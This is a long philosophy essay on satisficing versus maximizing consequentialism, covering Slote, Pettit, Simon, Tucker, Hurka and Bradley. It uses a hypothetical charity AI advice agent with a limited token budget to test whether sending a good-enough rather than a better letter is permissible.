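# Satisficing Consequentialism and the Duty to Help for AI Agents with Limited Compute

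## Consequentialism, aid and agents with limited compute

Consequentialism is a family of moral theories on which what is right depends only on consequences. Its best-known member is utilitarianism, the doctrine of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, which measures consequences by the well-being of everyone they affect. Other consequentialists also count such goods as knowledge, friendship or fairness. Act consequentialism applies the idea to one act at a time: whether an act is right depends only on how good its own consequences are. (Rule consequentialism takes a detour, and asks whether the act conforms to the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good.)

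According to maximizing consequentialism, the traditional view, an act is right if nothing else the agent could have done would have had better consequences, and wrong otherwise (Eggleston 2014, *Act utilitarianism*). If A is the set of acts open to the agent and V(a) is the value of the consequences of act a, then a is right if and only if V(a) ≥ V(b) for every b in A. Eggleston, like many philosophers, uses "act consequentialism" only for this maximizing view. In its wider usage, the term also covers theories that judge acts purely by their consequences but require less than the best.

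The formula compares the agent's options with one another, not with a perfect outcome. Eggleston imagines an agent with seven possible acts and ranks the seven worlds that would result. If one world ranks first, the act that leads to it is obligatory and the other six are wrong. If several tie for first, the agent may choose any of the acts that lead to them. The theory requires the agent only to do as well as the present options allow, which leaves room for later improvement. Some critics had misread it when they objected that nobody can ever maximize because there will always be more good to do tomorrow.

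V can stand for the value an act actually produces or for its expected value, the average value of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* illustrates the difference with Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes and the teenager dies. Alice acted wrongly, though perhaps without blame, if we judge her act by its actual consequences, but not if we judge it by the consequences she could reasonably expect. Expected value is the natural measure for deciding how long to search or think, since nobody knows beforehand what another hour of work will turn up.

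One argument for requiring the best outcome starts from fairness. In Eggleston's account of it, morality exists mainly to settle conflicts between people's interests. A person's claim is as strong as the gain or loss they face, and the claims of several people add up. Anyone who settles every conflict in favour of the weightier claims will therefore always choose an outcome with the most total well-being available. The argument is weakest where it adds up claims. T. M. Scanlon described a man trapped in a television station's transmitter room, in great pain from electric shocks, whose rescue would interrupt a World Cup match. With enough viewers, the sum favours waiting until the match is over, but Scanlon held that we should rescue the man at once.

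### New shoes and evenings off

Most objections to maximizing consequentialism come from much more ordinary cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person whose old shoes are dirty but serviceable, and who could either spend $100 on a new pair or give it to a charity that would use it to save a life. Giving has far better consequences, so under maximizing consequentialism buying the shoes is wrong, not merely a little less admirable.

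The same demand applies to time as to money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* gives the example of an evening of television, which is wrong if the viewer could do more good at a food bank. Volunteering there is also wrong if delivering medical aid in Africa would do still more good. Giving has to continue as long as each gift helps the recipient more than it hurts the giver.

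In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) began from a principle weaker than maximizing: if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning must wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. Singer argued that neither distance nor the presence of other possible helpers changes this duty, so the money we spend on clothes just to look well dressed should go to famine relief. He concluded that, as the world stood, people ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering. But the pond case is not enough to establish a duty to maximize. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral demands, that would require agreement about a much harsher case, in which the rescuer must give up both legs to save one child or die to save two.

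Everyday morality treats much of this generosity as supererogatory, meaning that it does more good than duty requires and is not wrong to omit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), the modern debate began in 1958 with J. O. Urmson, who complained that the usual division of acts into obligatory, permitted and prohibited had no place for a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. In *Satisficing*, Turri gives a less extreme example, comparing a gift of five percent of one's income to famine relief with a gift of fifty percent. Most people think the larger gift is better and the smaller one is permissible.

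Under maximizing consequentialism, no act can do more good than duty requires. The agent's duty is to choose the best available option, or any one of the best if several tie, and every other choice is wrong.

Maximizing consequentialism therefore faces the demandingness objection. It requires people to give up their money, their leisure and even their lives whenever doing so would produce more good overall. Objectors say that no reasonable morality requires that much, so the theory must be false.

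Singer replied to such objections that our ordinary standards are at fault, while others changed the theory. Michael Slote, for example, proposed satisficing consequentialism, which holds that an act is right if its consequences are good enough, even if better ones were available. The objections concern only losses to the agent who has the duty, so their force in the case of an AI system depends on whether the system has anything to lose.

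### Criterion of rightness and decision procedure

Maximizers can also reply that their critics mistake a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, for a decision procedure, which is the method by which an agent chooses. Bales (1971) argued in *Act-utilitarianism* that complaints about the practical difficulty of applying the theory fail because they do not distinguish the two.

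Emergencies best show the gap between judging acts by their outcomes and deciding by estimating those outcomes. If a child falls into a canal and the best outcome depends on a bystander jumping in at once, a bystander who first estimates the consequences of jumping, shouting and running for help will reach the water too late. By the maximizing criterion, stopping to work out which act is best would therefore be wrong. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, concluded that someone who cares about outcomes has reason to cultivate a disposition to act fast in obvious emergencies. He used the term "sophisticated consequentialist" for a person who is committed to acting for the best but not to any particular way of deciding.

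Railton also took up an old puzzle about deliberation. Before I think about a choice, it seems I must decide how long to think about it. But that decision takes time too, so I must first decide how long to spend on that, and so on without end. Railton's answer was that people can avoid this regress by developing standing dispositions to give a decision more or less time according to its apparent importance, the information available and how predictable the result is.

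The distinction helps less against the demandingness objection. A person who would ignore a very strict rule may do more good by adopting a milder one, and a maximizer can recommend the milder rule as a procedure. But the objection is about what people are morally permitted to do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral demands notes, the maximizing criterion still makes every act that falls short of the best objectively wrong, even if the person followed a sensible rule.

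"Good enough" can be a criterion of rightness or a decision procedure. As a criterion, it means that an act can be right even if it falls short of the best. As a procedure, it tells an agent to stop once a result passes some threshold, and a maximizer may adopt it to save time. Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, allows that a threshold for outcomes might have some merit as a procedure, since it could reduce the thinking that morality demands, though he doubts that it is the best candidate. So an agent's use of such a rule does not by itself support satisficing consequentialism.

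### Inference budgets and what they cost

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* observes that people and all other thinkers with bodies have limited speed, memory and processing power. Faster machines raise these limits but don't remove them. The article opens with an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, in which someone with only 140 logically independent beliefs wants to know whether they are consistent with one another. The beliefs can be true or false in 2^140 combinations, and an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them all.

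An AI system's inference budget is usually a much nearer limit in daily use. Inference is the stage after training, when the model runs and responds to requests, and the budget is the computation the system may use to answer and act. One can measure it in tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), time or money. With more tokens, a system can look up another source, draft a second version or check its arithmetic.

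Tokens used on one task are not available for another. Their opportunity cost is the value of their best alternative use, and it remains even when a model becomes more capable. If a new model does twice as much good with every token, each token it uses on one task also forgoes twice as much good elsewhere. The opportunity cost is zero only when the budget exceeds what every worthwhile use requires, for example when nobody is waiting, the unused allowance expires at midnight, and leaving it unused saves no money or electricity.

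A limited compute budget removes some acts from A, the set of acts open to the agent, but it also limits what the agent can work out about the acts that remain. An agent with few tokens left may still have enough to write the ideal letter, if the letter is short, without knowing which letter is ideal. A maximizing theory that judges acts by their actual consequences counts sending that letter as an available act and everything else as wrong. The theory can account for the agent's limited knowledge once value means expected value given what the agent has worked out so far, and further computation becomes another option, which uses some of the budget and has an uncertain benefit.

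### The advice agent

Suppose a charity runs an AI agent to help people with benefit claims and medical letters. One woman wants to appeal a refused disability benefit, and a man who has come home from hospital cannot understand a letter about his medicines. An adequate answer gets the facts right, names the deadline and tells the person what to do next. Each such answer takes about 20,000 tokens, and the agent has two million tokens a day, so it can help about a hundred people a day. If it uses 40,000 tokens on each person, it can give better help, but only to fifty people.

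Suppose also that it can always improve an answer by working longer. It might find a closer precedent for the woman's appeal, or rewrite the explanation of the medicines in plainer words, and after that there would be something else to mend. The improvements tend to get smaller, but they never quite run out. (Readers who doubt that software can act rightly or wrongly may ask instead how the charity may build it to behave.)

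A satisficing consequentialist can let the agent stop at an adequate answer because it is good enough. Suppose another 20,000 tokens could either slightly sharpen the woman's appeal or give the man the only explanation he will get. On any plausible figures, a maximizer would also tell the agent to stop working on the appeal, but because the tokens would do more good for the man. Robert Goodin, whom Eggleston quotes, said the best sense he could make of satisficing was maximizing with the time and information required taken into account. When nobody else is waiting, the two views can disagree. The satisficer still lets the agent stop, since the woman's answer is just as adequate, while the maximizer may tell it to continue because the tokens have no better use.

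May an agent hand over an adequate answer when it already has a better one? Suppose the agent has written two appeal letters for the woman. Both are finished and the same length, and sending either uses the same few tokens. Both are adequate, but the agent has compared them and expects the second to give her a better chance of winning, because it cites a medical report that the first leaves out. If the agent sends the first, her chances are lower, and the man with the hospital letter gets no more of the budget than if it had sent the second.

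## Slote's case for doing good enough, and Pettit's reply

A maximizer has to say that the agent acts wrongly if it sends the first, weaker letter. Michael Slote thought a consequentialist could disagree. In *Satisficing Consequentialism* (1984), his half of a symposium with Philip Pettit, he argued that people may sometimes do less good than they could, even when doing more would be no trouble. Pettit replied that it is irrational to choose the worse option without some other reason to choose it.

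### Two claims in one theory

Slote began by separating two claims that consequentialists had usually treated as one. The first is that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. The second is that an act is right only if its consequences are the best available. Slote kept the first claim but dropped the second, which doesn't follow from it. An examiner, for example, can grade a test purely by the number of correct answers and still set the pass mark below 100 percent.

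A year later, in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, Slote (1985) specified that the consequences must be good enough in comparison with those of the other acts open to the agent. In the 1984 paper, he had suggested that "enough" might be a percentage of the best. If a* is the best act available and p is a fraction, then a is right if and only if V(a) ≥ p × V(a*). Setting p at 1 gives maximizing consequentialism.

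Suppose the first letter gives the woman a 60 percent chance of winning her appeal and the second gives her 65 percent, and that only her chance of winning matters. The first letter then achieves about 92 percent of the best available value, so the agent may send either letter if p is 0.9 but must send the second if p is 0.95.

Earlier utilitarians had also stopped short of maximizing. Bentham's early statement of the principle of utility approved of any act that adds more to happiness than it takes away. Karl Popper thought that we have a duty to relieve suffering but no duty to make people happier who are already doing well. Slote rejected both versions. Bentham's test is too lenient when much better options are open, since an act that does slightly more good than harm passes even if the agent could have done a thousand times as much good. It is too strict when every option does more harm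 than good, since it rejects even the least harmful one. Popper's version would still have us relieve as much suffering as we can, and there is a great deal of it. It also gives us no duty to help people who are not suffering, even if we could greatly improve their lives without any sacrifice.

### Ending a search and refusing a better offer

Slote took the word "satisficing" from economics, where Herbert Simon had introduced it. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon attacked the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant about his surroundings, has stable preferences and can calculate which course of action ranks highest. Real people can't do this, and Simon wanted a rule they could follow.

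His rule simplifies choice in two ways, as Byron explains in his *Introduction* to *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a 2004 collection of essays. The chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones instead of giving each a number. She then picks any act whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, so she doesn't have to consider their probabilities. Byron imagines a day at the races with $10 to bet. One horse pays $50 in all and has a 20 percent chance of winning, while a long shot pays $250 and has a 4 percent chance. A maximizer has to weigh each payoff by its probability. A gambler who would be satisfied with winning more than $100, or with losing her stake after a real chance of a big win, can back the long shot because both of its outcomes would satisfy her. Her other options don't meet that standard, since not betting guarantees a dull afternoon and the other horse might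 win her only $50.

A searcher can also use the rule to decide when to stop looking. When options turn up one at a time, she sets an aspiration level, the minimum she will accept, and takes the first option that reaches it. For example, someone who needs a wine for dinner stops at the first suitable bottle.

Simon considered the objection that a rational seller would rather get $25,000 for a house than $16,000, even if both prices are satisfactory. One of his answers was that offers may come in sequence, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before she sees the next. When several satisfactory options are open at once, Simon's choosers take the best. Slote quotes a later article in which Simon wrote that a firm in this position "will choose the best of those known to be available."

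Ending a search early is different from turning down a better option already in view. Someone who stops looking doesn't know what she is missing and saves the effort of looking further, whereas rejecting an option she knows is better may save her nothing. Simon's rule lets the advice agent stop drafting once it has an adequate letter, but it doesn't let the agent send the worse of two finished letters that it has already compared.

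A maximizer may also stop searching early to save time for something better, so it need not be slower than a satisficer. In an example from Couto's review of *Satisficing and Maximizing* (2006), Kate is looking for a satisfactory toothpaste, and if her standards are high, she may have to try a second shop. An optimizer who took the search time into account might already have stopped looking.

### Less than the best for oneself

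Slote approached morality through prudence, starting with people who accept less than the best for themselves. In his simplest example, a man has to move and sell his house. He asks for a price he considers good, although a somewhat higher one might well bring him more. Slote stipulates that the man isn't worried about failing to sell, isn't avoiding the effort of working out a better price and isn't so rich that the money would mean nothing to him. He just thinks a good price is good enough. The example is meant to show that a reasonable person need not always seek the best, but no one in it has yet refused a better offer.

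In Slote's 1985 version of the example, a buyer has made a firm bid on a house and doesn't expect an answer for several days, because he believes the seller is out of town. The estate agent advises the seller to wait, since the bid is safe and a better one may come in, but the seller accepts at once. This version comes closer to a case of rejecting a better option, because the seller turns down a course with a higher expected value, though not an actual higher price.

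The philosophers Alan Donagan and Jonathan Glover had suggested that Slote's view implied such a seller might refuse a firm $90,000 in order to take a firm $80,000. Slote denied in a footnote that this followed. He wrote that holding out for more money can look like "grubbing", but that accepting a higher price that is firmly on offer is not grubbing. He added that a seller can never be quite sure he won't need the other $10,000. The agent's second letter is much more like the firm $90,000 than like the chance of another bid, so even Slote's moderate seller is a poor model for an agent that sends the first.

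Slote's example of the afternoon snack comes closer to what he needed. You have had a good lunch and are neither hungry nor full. A refrigerator beside your desk holds free snacks, and you know you would enjoy one, but you don't take any. You aren't on a diet, too busy, or worried about spoiling your dinner; you are fine as you are. You knowingly pass up an enjoyment within reach, and few of us would call that irrational. But so little is at stake that one may doubt whether the snack would have made your life any better.

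Slote therefore gave an example with higher stakes. A fairy-tale hero has one wish and asks for a pot of gold, or for enough money to keep himself and his family in comfort. He could have asked for more and can admit that more would have made him better off, but he stands by his choice when the giver of the wish asks whether he is sure. Slote observes that characters in fairy tales usually suffer for their foolishness, yet this wish isn't generally presented as foolish. He calls people like this hero moderate. Unlike ascetics, who deliberately leave themselves unsatisfied, they want to be well off but lose interest in having more after a certain point.

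### Less than the best for others

Slote's moral examples are similar. In one, a car carrying a family of four breaks down outside a resort hotel late one evening. The family can't afford a room or a meal, and the manager, who thinks it would be wrong not to help, gives them a cabin for the night. She goes down the list of empty cabins only until she finds one that is in good repair and large enough. She also gives them a good meal, though not the best the hotel could provide. Slote thinks she has done all that morality requires.

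A battlefield medic treats the first badly wounded soldier he comes to, without checking whether someone nearby is more badly hurt. A doctor who wants to relieve suffering goes to work in India because the need there moves her, without working out whether she could do more good elsewhere. Both examples are meant to show that we don't expect even dedicated helpers to look for where they could do the most good.

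In the last example, a warrior who has fought well is dying in a good cause, and the gods offer him a wish for the family he leaves behind. He asks that they be comfortably well off, though he could have asked that they be as well off as possible. This is the same choice as in the fairy-tale example, except that the wish affects other people.

A maximizer can explain some of these cases easily. Nobody is treated while the medic compares wounds, so helping the first serious case may well be the best policy. Most people think the doctor may have some say in where she spends her own life. The manager's choice of cabin is harder to explain, since she could read the rest of the short list in less than a minute. The meal and the warrior's wish are also harder to explain, because no search is needed to find the better option.

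The manager and the warrior could both do better at no loss to themselves. The better cabin would otherwise stand empty, and a dying man loses nothing if his family becomes rich. Slote's argument therefore doesn't depend on personal sacrifice, unlike the usual complaint that maximizing consequentialism is too demanding. He says in the lectures that, by ordinary moral standards, we may sometimes choose the lesser good even when the greater would require no personal sacrifice and violate no moral constraint. If he is right, this permission could extend to an AI system with no interests of its own, and it would cover the agent that sends the first letter.

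The satisficing view also allows for supererogation, which maximizing consequentialism cannot do. If duty requires only that the warrior wish for a comfortable life for his family, then wishing for something better goes beyond duty.

### Pettit's thesis B

Pettit's reply depends on distinguishing motivated from unmotivated submaximization. To submaximize is to choose an option when a better one is available. The choice is motivated if some further reason favours it, such as a promise to keep or time to save, and unmotivated otherwise. Pettit accepted that motivated submaximization can be rational, but his thesis B was that unmotivated submaximization is irrational.

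The agent can justify sending the first letter by saying that it is good enough. But the second is good enough too, so this is no reason to prefer the first. The agent has also judged the second letter better, because it gives the woman a higher chance of winning. In an unmotivated case there is nothing else to consider, so on this argument an agent that sends the first letter acts against its own reasons.

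Pettit also argued that when we judge one option better than another, we are normally ready to choose it if nothing stands in the way. If someone ranks the second letter higher, can think of nothing against it, and still sees no more reason to send it than the first, it is hard to know what the ranking means to him.

Byron illustrates the puzzle with two bottles of wine. A man has a Zinfandel and a Shiraz, prefers the Zinfandel at the moment of choosing, and opens the Shiraz because it is satisfactory. If his preference already reflects every reason he has, the fact that the Shiraz is satisfactory cannot be a further reason to open it. Byron notes that the puzzle arises for people who judge choices by how well they bring about preferred outcomes, and that one might avoid it by thinking of rationality as a set of limited duties instead. But a consequentialist who does so has to explain where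 the duties come from, if not from the value of outcomes.

### Hidden motives

Pettit argued that Slote's characters seem so reasonable, even if thesis B is true, because we tend to imagine motives for them. The hero may be afraid of offending whoever grants the wish, or may expect great wealth to corrupt him or leave him bored with everything. In that case he has chosen what is best for himself, once we count more than money. Pettit also discussed ease of calculation and the value of moderation as general motives for accepting enough.

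Slote agreed that people sometimes have such motives but denied that they always do. He compared Pettit's treatment of the examples with the old argument that nobody is ever unselfish. According to that argument, a woman who dies to save others must have been pursuing her own good, since she was doing what she most wanted to do. Hardly any philosopher now accepts this. What a person wants can differ from what benefits her, and a man can turn down money that would have made him better off simply because he doesn't want it.

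We can find hidden motives too easily. Byron describes a general method for recasting any satisficer as a maximizer. We ask a driver what made her new car good enough and add each thing she mentions to her list of preferences, along with her wish not to spend more time or money on the search. Her choice then comes out as the best one. Because the method works for every choice, it tells us little about any particular one.

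But Pettit doesn't need to show that everyone has a hidden motive. According to Thesis B, people can turn down the better option for no further reason, but it is irrational to do so. To test this, we have to remove the other motives from Slote's examples and see whether the choices still look reasonable. Declining the snack probably does, though perhaps only because it matters so little. The warrior's choice looks much less reasonable. If the gods assured him that greater wealth would make his children happier for the rest of their lives, without spoiling them or depriving anyone else, and he still said no, his children could fairly ask why, and "you had enough" would be a strange answer.

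### Slote's reasons of moderation

Slote gave Pettit two direct answers in 1985. One was that rational choice doesn't always require a reason for preferring what we choose. Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical story, starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Slote recalled reading that the British statesman Arthur Balfour once spent twenty minutes trying to decide between the left and right staircases on his way to a party. People who just pick a staircase are not irrational. But the staircases were equally good, and Pettit's argument starts from options that differ in value, as the two letters do.

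The other answer was that a moderate person does have a reason to take less, namely that the better option offers far more than he needs. This reason won't motivate a maximizer, but Slote thought it was still real, just as a reason to help others is real even if it doesn't motivate an egoist. To isolate the reason, he used the example of a free newspaper. Many of us, offered one copy or two, would take one because we have no use for a second, even if it would be no trouble to carry and nobody else would go without. Slote concluded that lack of need is a reason in its own right, and that it would be odd if such a reason could only break ties and never outweigh a gain in well-being.

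The last step is doubtful because the newspaper example shows only that lack of need can decide between otherwise equal options. A consideration can be real and still be too weak to outweigh anything that matters. The reason also changes when one person chooses for another. I can turn down a second dessert because I don't need it, but it is much less clear that the warrior can turn down his children's happiness on the ground that they don't need it. The woman with the refused claim does need to win her appeal, so the reason doesn't apply to her.

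Even if lack of need is as strong a reason as Slote thought, appealing to it concedes a good deal to Pettit, because a person who has a reason to prefer the smaller good is no longer submaximizing without a motive. Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, therefore classes Slote's examples as something very close to motivated submaximization. Slote's moderate person prefers the better option when other things are equal, and takes less only because lack of need counts against the better one.

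Using this reason within consequentialism raises a second difficulty. Slote himself describes the moderate person's reasons as non-consequentialist, and if rightness depends only on how good the consequences are, a reason of another kind cannot help to make an act right. van Roojen (2004) came to a similar conclusion in *The plausibility of satisficing and the role of good in ordinary thought*. He thinks that taking less than the best can be rational, but only if some reasons for action have nothing to do with maximizing value of any sort, and that satisficing therefore has no good defence inside an overall consequentialist theory.

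### Reasons that permit without requiring

Tucker tries to defend satisficing without giving the satisficer a further reason. He first rules out easy excuses by supposing that the agent knows all the options and how they rank. He then describes four common motives for taking less than the best in such a situation:

- There may be no best option, as when a genie will grant any level of well-being one cares to name.
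- One may have special ties to particular people, such as one's family.
- Two goods may be impossible to measure on a common scale, so that getting the most of one means accepting less of the other.
- The best outcome may require violating someone's rights.

In each case a person can want as much good as possible and still have reason to settle for less. A true satisficer, in Tucker's sense, wants only a certain amount of the good. She wants it purely for its own sake and takes a lesser option because it gives her that amount.

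The objection to satisficing that Tucker considers most popular has two premises. The first is that a better option always gives us some reason to choose it. The second is that when we have such a reason, we may choose the worse option only if something else counts in its favour. Together they rule out satisficing. Tucker accepts the first premise but rejects the second.

He does so by distinguishing two things a reason can do. It can justify a choice, which makes the choice appropriate unless something stronger stands against it, and it can require a choice, which makes it inappropriate to choose otherwise without an adequate reason. The pain of an operation requires me to avoid the operation unless I have a good reason to have it, such as saving my life. The pleasure of a snack justifies eating it, but perhaps I can ignore that pleasure without any excuse. Tucker proposes that goodness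 itself works in both ways. Below the level of "enough", the fact that an option is better both justifies and requires choosing it, but above that level it only justifies choosing it.

Tucker imagines choosing between a life with nine million units of well-being and one with nine million and one. The extra unit justifies choosing the second life, but on his proposal it doesn't require that choice, because the first life is already more than good enough and its nine million units are themselves a reason to choose it. A consequentialist can use this defence, unlike van Roojen's, because only the amount of good matters, although it matters differently above and below the threshold.

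This is the best answer to thesis B because it addresses the premise on which the thesis depends. Pettit assumes that we have to follow any unopposed reason, and according to Tucker the critics of satisficing have hardly argued for that. But Tucker offers no positive argument for his own proposal either, and describes the result as a stalemate. His proposal also needs a threshold, and for the purposes of his article, an option is good enough if it leaves the agent well off. If we apply that to helping others, a disabled woman who may be about to lose her income is below the threshold. The agent would then have to send the second letter because it gives her a better chance, even on a satisficer's account of how reasons work.

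### A threshold measured from the best

Pettit's last objection was to Slote's suggestion that "enough" might be a percentage of the best. This standard seems to undermine a common reason for satisficing, that it saves the labour of comparing options. To know whether an option reaches 90 percent of the best, it seems we have to know how good the best is, which requires evaluating every option. The satisficer then does all the work of a maximizer and ends up with a worse result, when she could take the best option, which she has already identified.

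This is clearly right for the two letters, because the agent has already written and compared both, so a lower standard saves it nothing. The point is less secure while the agent is still searching, because an upper limit on the value of the best option can sometimes replace a full comparison. No letter can give the woman more than a 100 percent chance, so if a draft gives her a 92 percent chance, the agent knows without writing another that the draft reaches at least 90 percent of the best. Computer scientists use the same idea for problems with too many options to check. For a round trip between points on a map, measured in straight lines, simple methods can guarantee a route no more than twice as long as the shortest without finding the shortest.

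If a draft is at 60 percent, the agent can't use the limit to judge how close the draft is to the best possible letter, which might offer 61 percent or 95 percent. The agent would have to explore further to find out, which Simon's fixed aspiration level makes unnecessary. But a fixed level has a drawback for Slote's theory, because it doesn't depend on how much better the agent could easily have done.

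### Whether rational and moral satisficing stand or fall together

Slote hoped that each kind of satisficing would make the other more plausible. If a reasonable person can accept less than the best for herself, it is easier to believe that a decent person can accept less than the best for others. Pettit's argument threatens both kinds, since it applies to any ranking of options, whether by the agent's own good or by everyone's. Tucker also says that his argument doesn't depend on the difference between them.

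The contributors to *Satisficing and Maximizing* mostly agreed about prudence but disagreed about other matters. According to Couto, four of them (Byron, David Schmidtz, Jan Narveson and James Dreier) deny that accepting less can be rational except as a means to some larger gain. Dreier (2004), in *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't*, argues that ethical and rational satisficing begin with the same problem. A satisficer has to be able to call an option better without already meaning that it is the one to aim at, and it isn't obvious that anyone can.

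Dreier thinks the problem is fatal in the case of rationality. Decision theory derives an option's utility from the agent's preferences, so if an agent prefers an option, that option has the higher utility. Examples from ordinary life don't help, because they always turn out to be examples of something other than satisficing. In Dreier's example, Hannah is selling her house and decides to take the first bid above $200,000. She can't wait forever, so a maximizer would readily approve of her rule.

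Dreier argues that ethics differs from rationality because it contains two points of view. As Couto reports the argument, a saint and a person who merely does her duty can judge the same act by different standards. The act may be better from the saint's point of view without being a duty. Rationality has only one point of view, because being rational means responding to whatever reasons one has.

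Dreier shows how the sentence "that would have been better, but you didn't have to do it" can make sense, but not when it is true. In most familiar examples of supererogation, the helper isn't obliged to give as much as a saint would, because giving more would require a sacrifice. For cases where it wouldn't, Byron raises the maximizer's question of what moral ground anyone could have for choosing the morally worse of two acts. He notes that a consequentialist can also deny that any acts are supererogatory, which would remove one of Slote's main reasons for changing the theory.

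Still, Dreier is right that refuting rational satisficing wouldn't settle the moral question. A man who turns down a free improvement to his own life may be irrational without doing anything wrong, and perhaps someone who gives the worse of two free gifts is odd but not immoral. The gap between irrationality and wrongdoing is narrower for the advice agent, whose whole task is to help. A charity that could choose how the agent behaves would have no reason to let it send the first letter, whether or not we call sending it wrong.

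The kind of good at stake may also matter. Couto imagines pills that give people knowledge without effort. Kate, who cares a great deal about geography, could take a pill with twelve units of geographical knowledge but takes one with six, and nobody would admire her moderation. Slote's cases get much of their appeal from being about snacks, desserts and money, which people often do have enough of. It is harder to see why anyone should turn down more knowledge, better health or a fairer hearing when they could have it without giving anything up.

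Slote returned to the argument in a 1989 book, *Beyond Optimizing*. In *Two Views of Satisficing* (2004), his chapter in the collection, he called the belief that satisficing can be rational for its own sake a minority view and left the debate to others. He also gave up satisficing consequentialism and turned to an ethics based on virtue and caring.

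## Definitions of "good enough" and the objection from preventing better outcomes

Slote never settled on one exact meaning for "good enough". Some of his characters stop because they already have plenty, like the person who leaves the free snacks in the refrigerator. His suggestion of a percentage instead compares what an agent does with the best she could have done. When other philosophers stated these ideas precisely, each version had the same problem. A standard that depends only on outcomes and accepts less than the best sometimes allows an agent to prevent a better outcome for no reason.

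### Absolute levels and comparisons with the best

In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, a chapter of the 2004 collection *Satisficing and Maximizing*, Hurka distinguishes two meanings of "good enough". In absolute-level satisficing, an outcome is good enough if it is above a fixed level of goodness. In comparative satisficing, an outcome is good enough if it is reasonably close to the best one the agent could bring about.

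To see where the absolute and comparative standards differ, suppose we score a person's condition from 0 to 100. The absolute standard requires a score of at least 50, and the comparative standard requires at least 80 percent of the largest improvement the agent can make.

| Condition now | Best the agent can achieve | Absolute level requires | Comparative standard requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
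| 10 | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| 55 | 75 | no improvement | 71 |

If the agent can raise someone from 10 to 60, both standards let her stop at 50. If she can raise the person only to 30, the absolute level is as strict as maximizing, because the person will stay below 50 whatever she does, while the comparative standard lets her stop at 26. But the comparative standard is much stricter when the person is already at 55, where the absolute level requires no help.

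Hurka rejects the comparative standard because it would let you relieve only most of a man's intense pain, even if you could relieve all of it without any sacrifice. It would also let you help only some people when many are in pain. Hurka finds the absolute level attractive, but only for goods such as pleasure and contentment.

### Four exact standards

Ben Bradley's *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006) turned these ideas into definitions precise enough to test. Rogers's *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (2010) quotes several of these definitions in reply.

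In Bradley's absolute version, an act is right if and only if its value is at least a fixed threshold n or no alternative has more value. The second clause covers situations where no option reaches n. If n is 20 and the options are worth 15, 10 and 0, every option would be wrong without that clause. With it, the agent must choose the option worth 15.

A comparative standard can use a fraction or a margin. The fraction is Slote's percentage, here called n. With a margin, an act a is right if and only if V(a) + n ≥ V(a*), where a* is the best act available, so a may fall short of the best by at most n units. A theory can also combine the two kinds of standard and accept any act that meets either. Hurka notes that Slote's writings suggest such a theory, since they contain claims of both kinds.

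Suppose an agent has four options, worth 100, 90, 20 and 0. (The abbreviations in the table are Bradley's.)

| Standard | Number chosen | Lowest value that passes | Options permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing | none | 100 | 100 |
| Absolute level (ALSC) | n = 20 | 20 | 100, 90, 20 |
| Fraction of the best (CSC1) | n = 0.25 | 25 | 100, 90 |
| Margin below the best (CSC2) | n = 10 | 90 | 100, 90 |
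| Level or margin | 20 or 10 | 20 | 100, 90, 20 |

The fraction and the margin agree here only because of the numbers chosen. If every option were worth ten times as much, the fraction of a quarter of the best would still let the agent choose between the top two, but the margin of 10 would leave her only the best.

The fraction also fails when every option is bad. If the best available outcome is worth −10, a quarter of that is −2.5, so even the best act falls below the threshold. Slote criticized Bentham's test for rejecting the least harmful act in a bad situation, but Slote's own percentage test does the same. Hurka avoids this problem by taking a percentage of the improvement the agent can make, which is positive whenever she can make things better.

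### The man on the couch

Bradley's objection starts with a man sitting on a couch. If he stays there, the outcome will be worth 100. If he gets up and prevents that outcome, the result will be worth 20. These values already include everything that happens to him, and he has no reason to get up.

With an absolute level of 20, he may get up. A fraction of 0.25 or a margin of 10 would forbid that, but either would let him get up if doing so reduced the outcome's value from 100 to 90. A stricter n reduces how much good he may destroy, but he may still destroy some unless n is so strict that only the best act passes.

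Bradley calls this the gratuitous prevention of goodness. An act is gratuitous in his sense, as Rogers explains, when the agent does it for no reason. The objection does not depend on the couch, or on any one of the definitions, and we can state it as a general argument:

1. A satisficing theory sometimes permits an act when a better one is available. Otherwise it is maximizing under another name.
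2. If rightness depends only on the value of outcomes, two situations whose options have the same values must also have the same right and wrong acts.
3. In some situations with those values, the better outcome will come about unless the agent steps in, and she has no reason to step in.
4. So the theory sometimes permits an agent to prevent a better outcome for no reason.
5. Preventing a better outcome for no reason is wrong.
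6. So the theory is false.

The second step is hard for a consequentialist to give up. Peter Vallentyne calls it "Supervenience", and in *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (2006) he treats it as part of the definition of consequentialism.

A satisficer can more plausibly question the fifth step, at least when the loss is tiny. Hurka thinks a bystander need not fetch a chocolate bar for someone who is already content, and few people would disagree. But suppose a friend is already on his way with the chocolate, and the bystander sends him home for no reason. The loss is just as small, but sending him home is mean. Weber defends a broader principle, on which an act is impermissible if a better alternative is no more burdensome, though he thinks everything depends on how finely we measure burdens. Chappell, who defends satisficing, describes the risk of condoning gratuitous prevention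 as perhaps the view's greatest problem in *Willpower Satisficing*.

Bradley also considered standards that apply the absolute level to the situation people end up in. If the level applies to the situation as a whole, an agent in a flourishing world is permitted to destroy a lot of value. For example, if the situation has a value of 500 and the level is 300, she may bring it down to 300.

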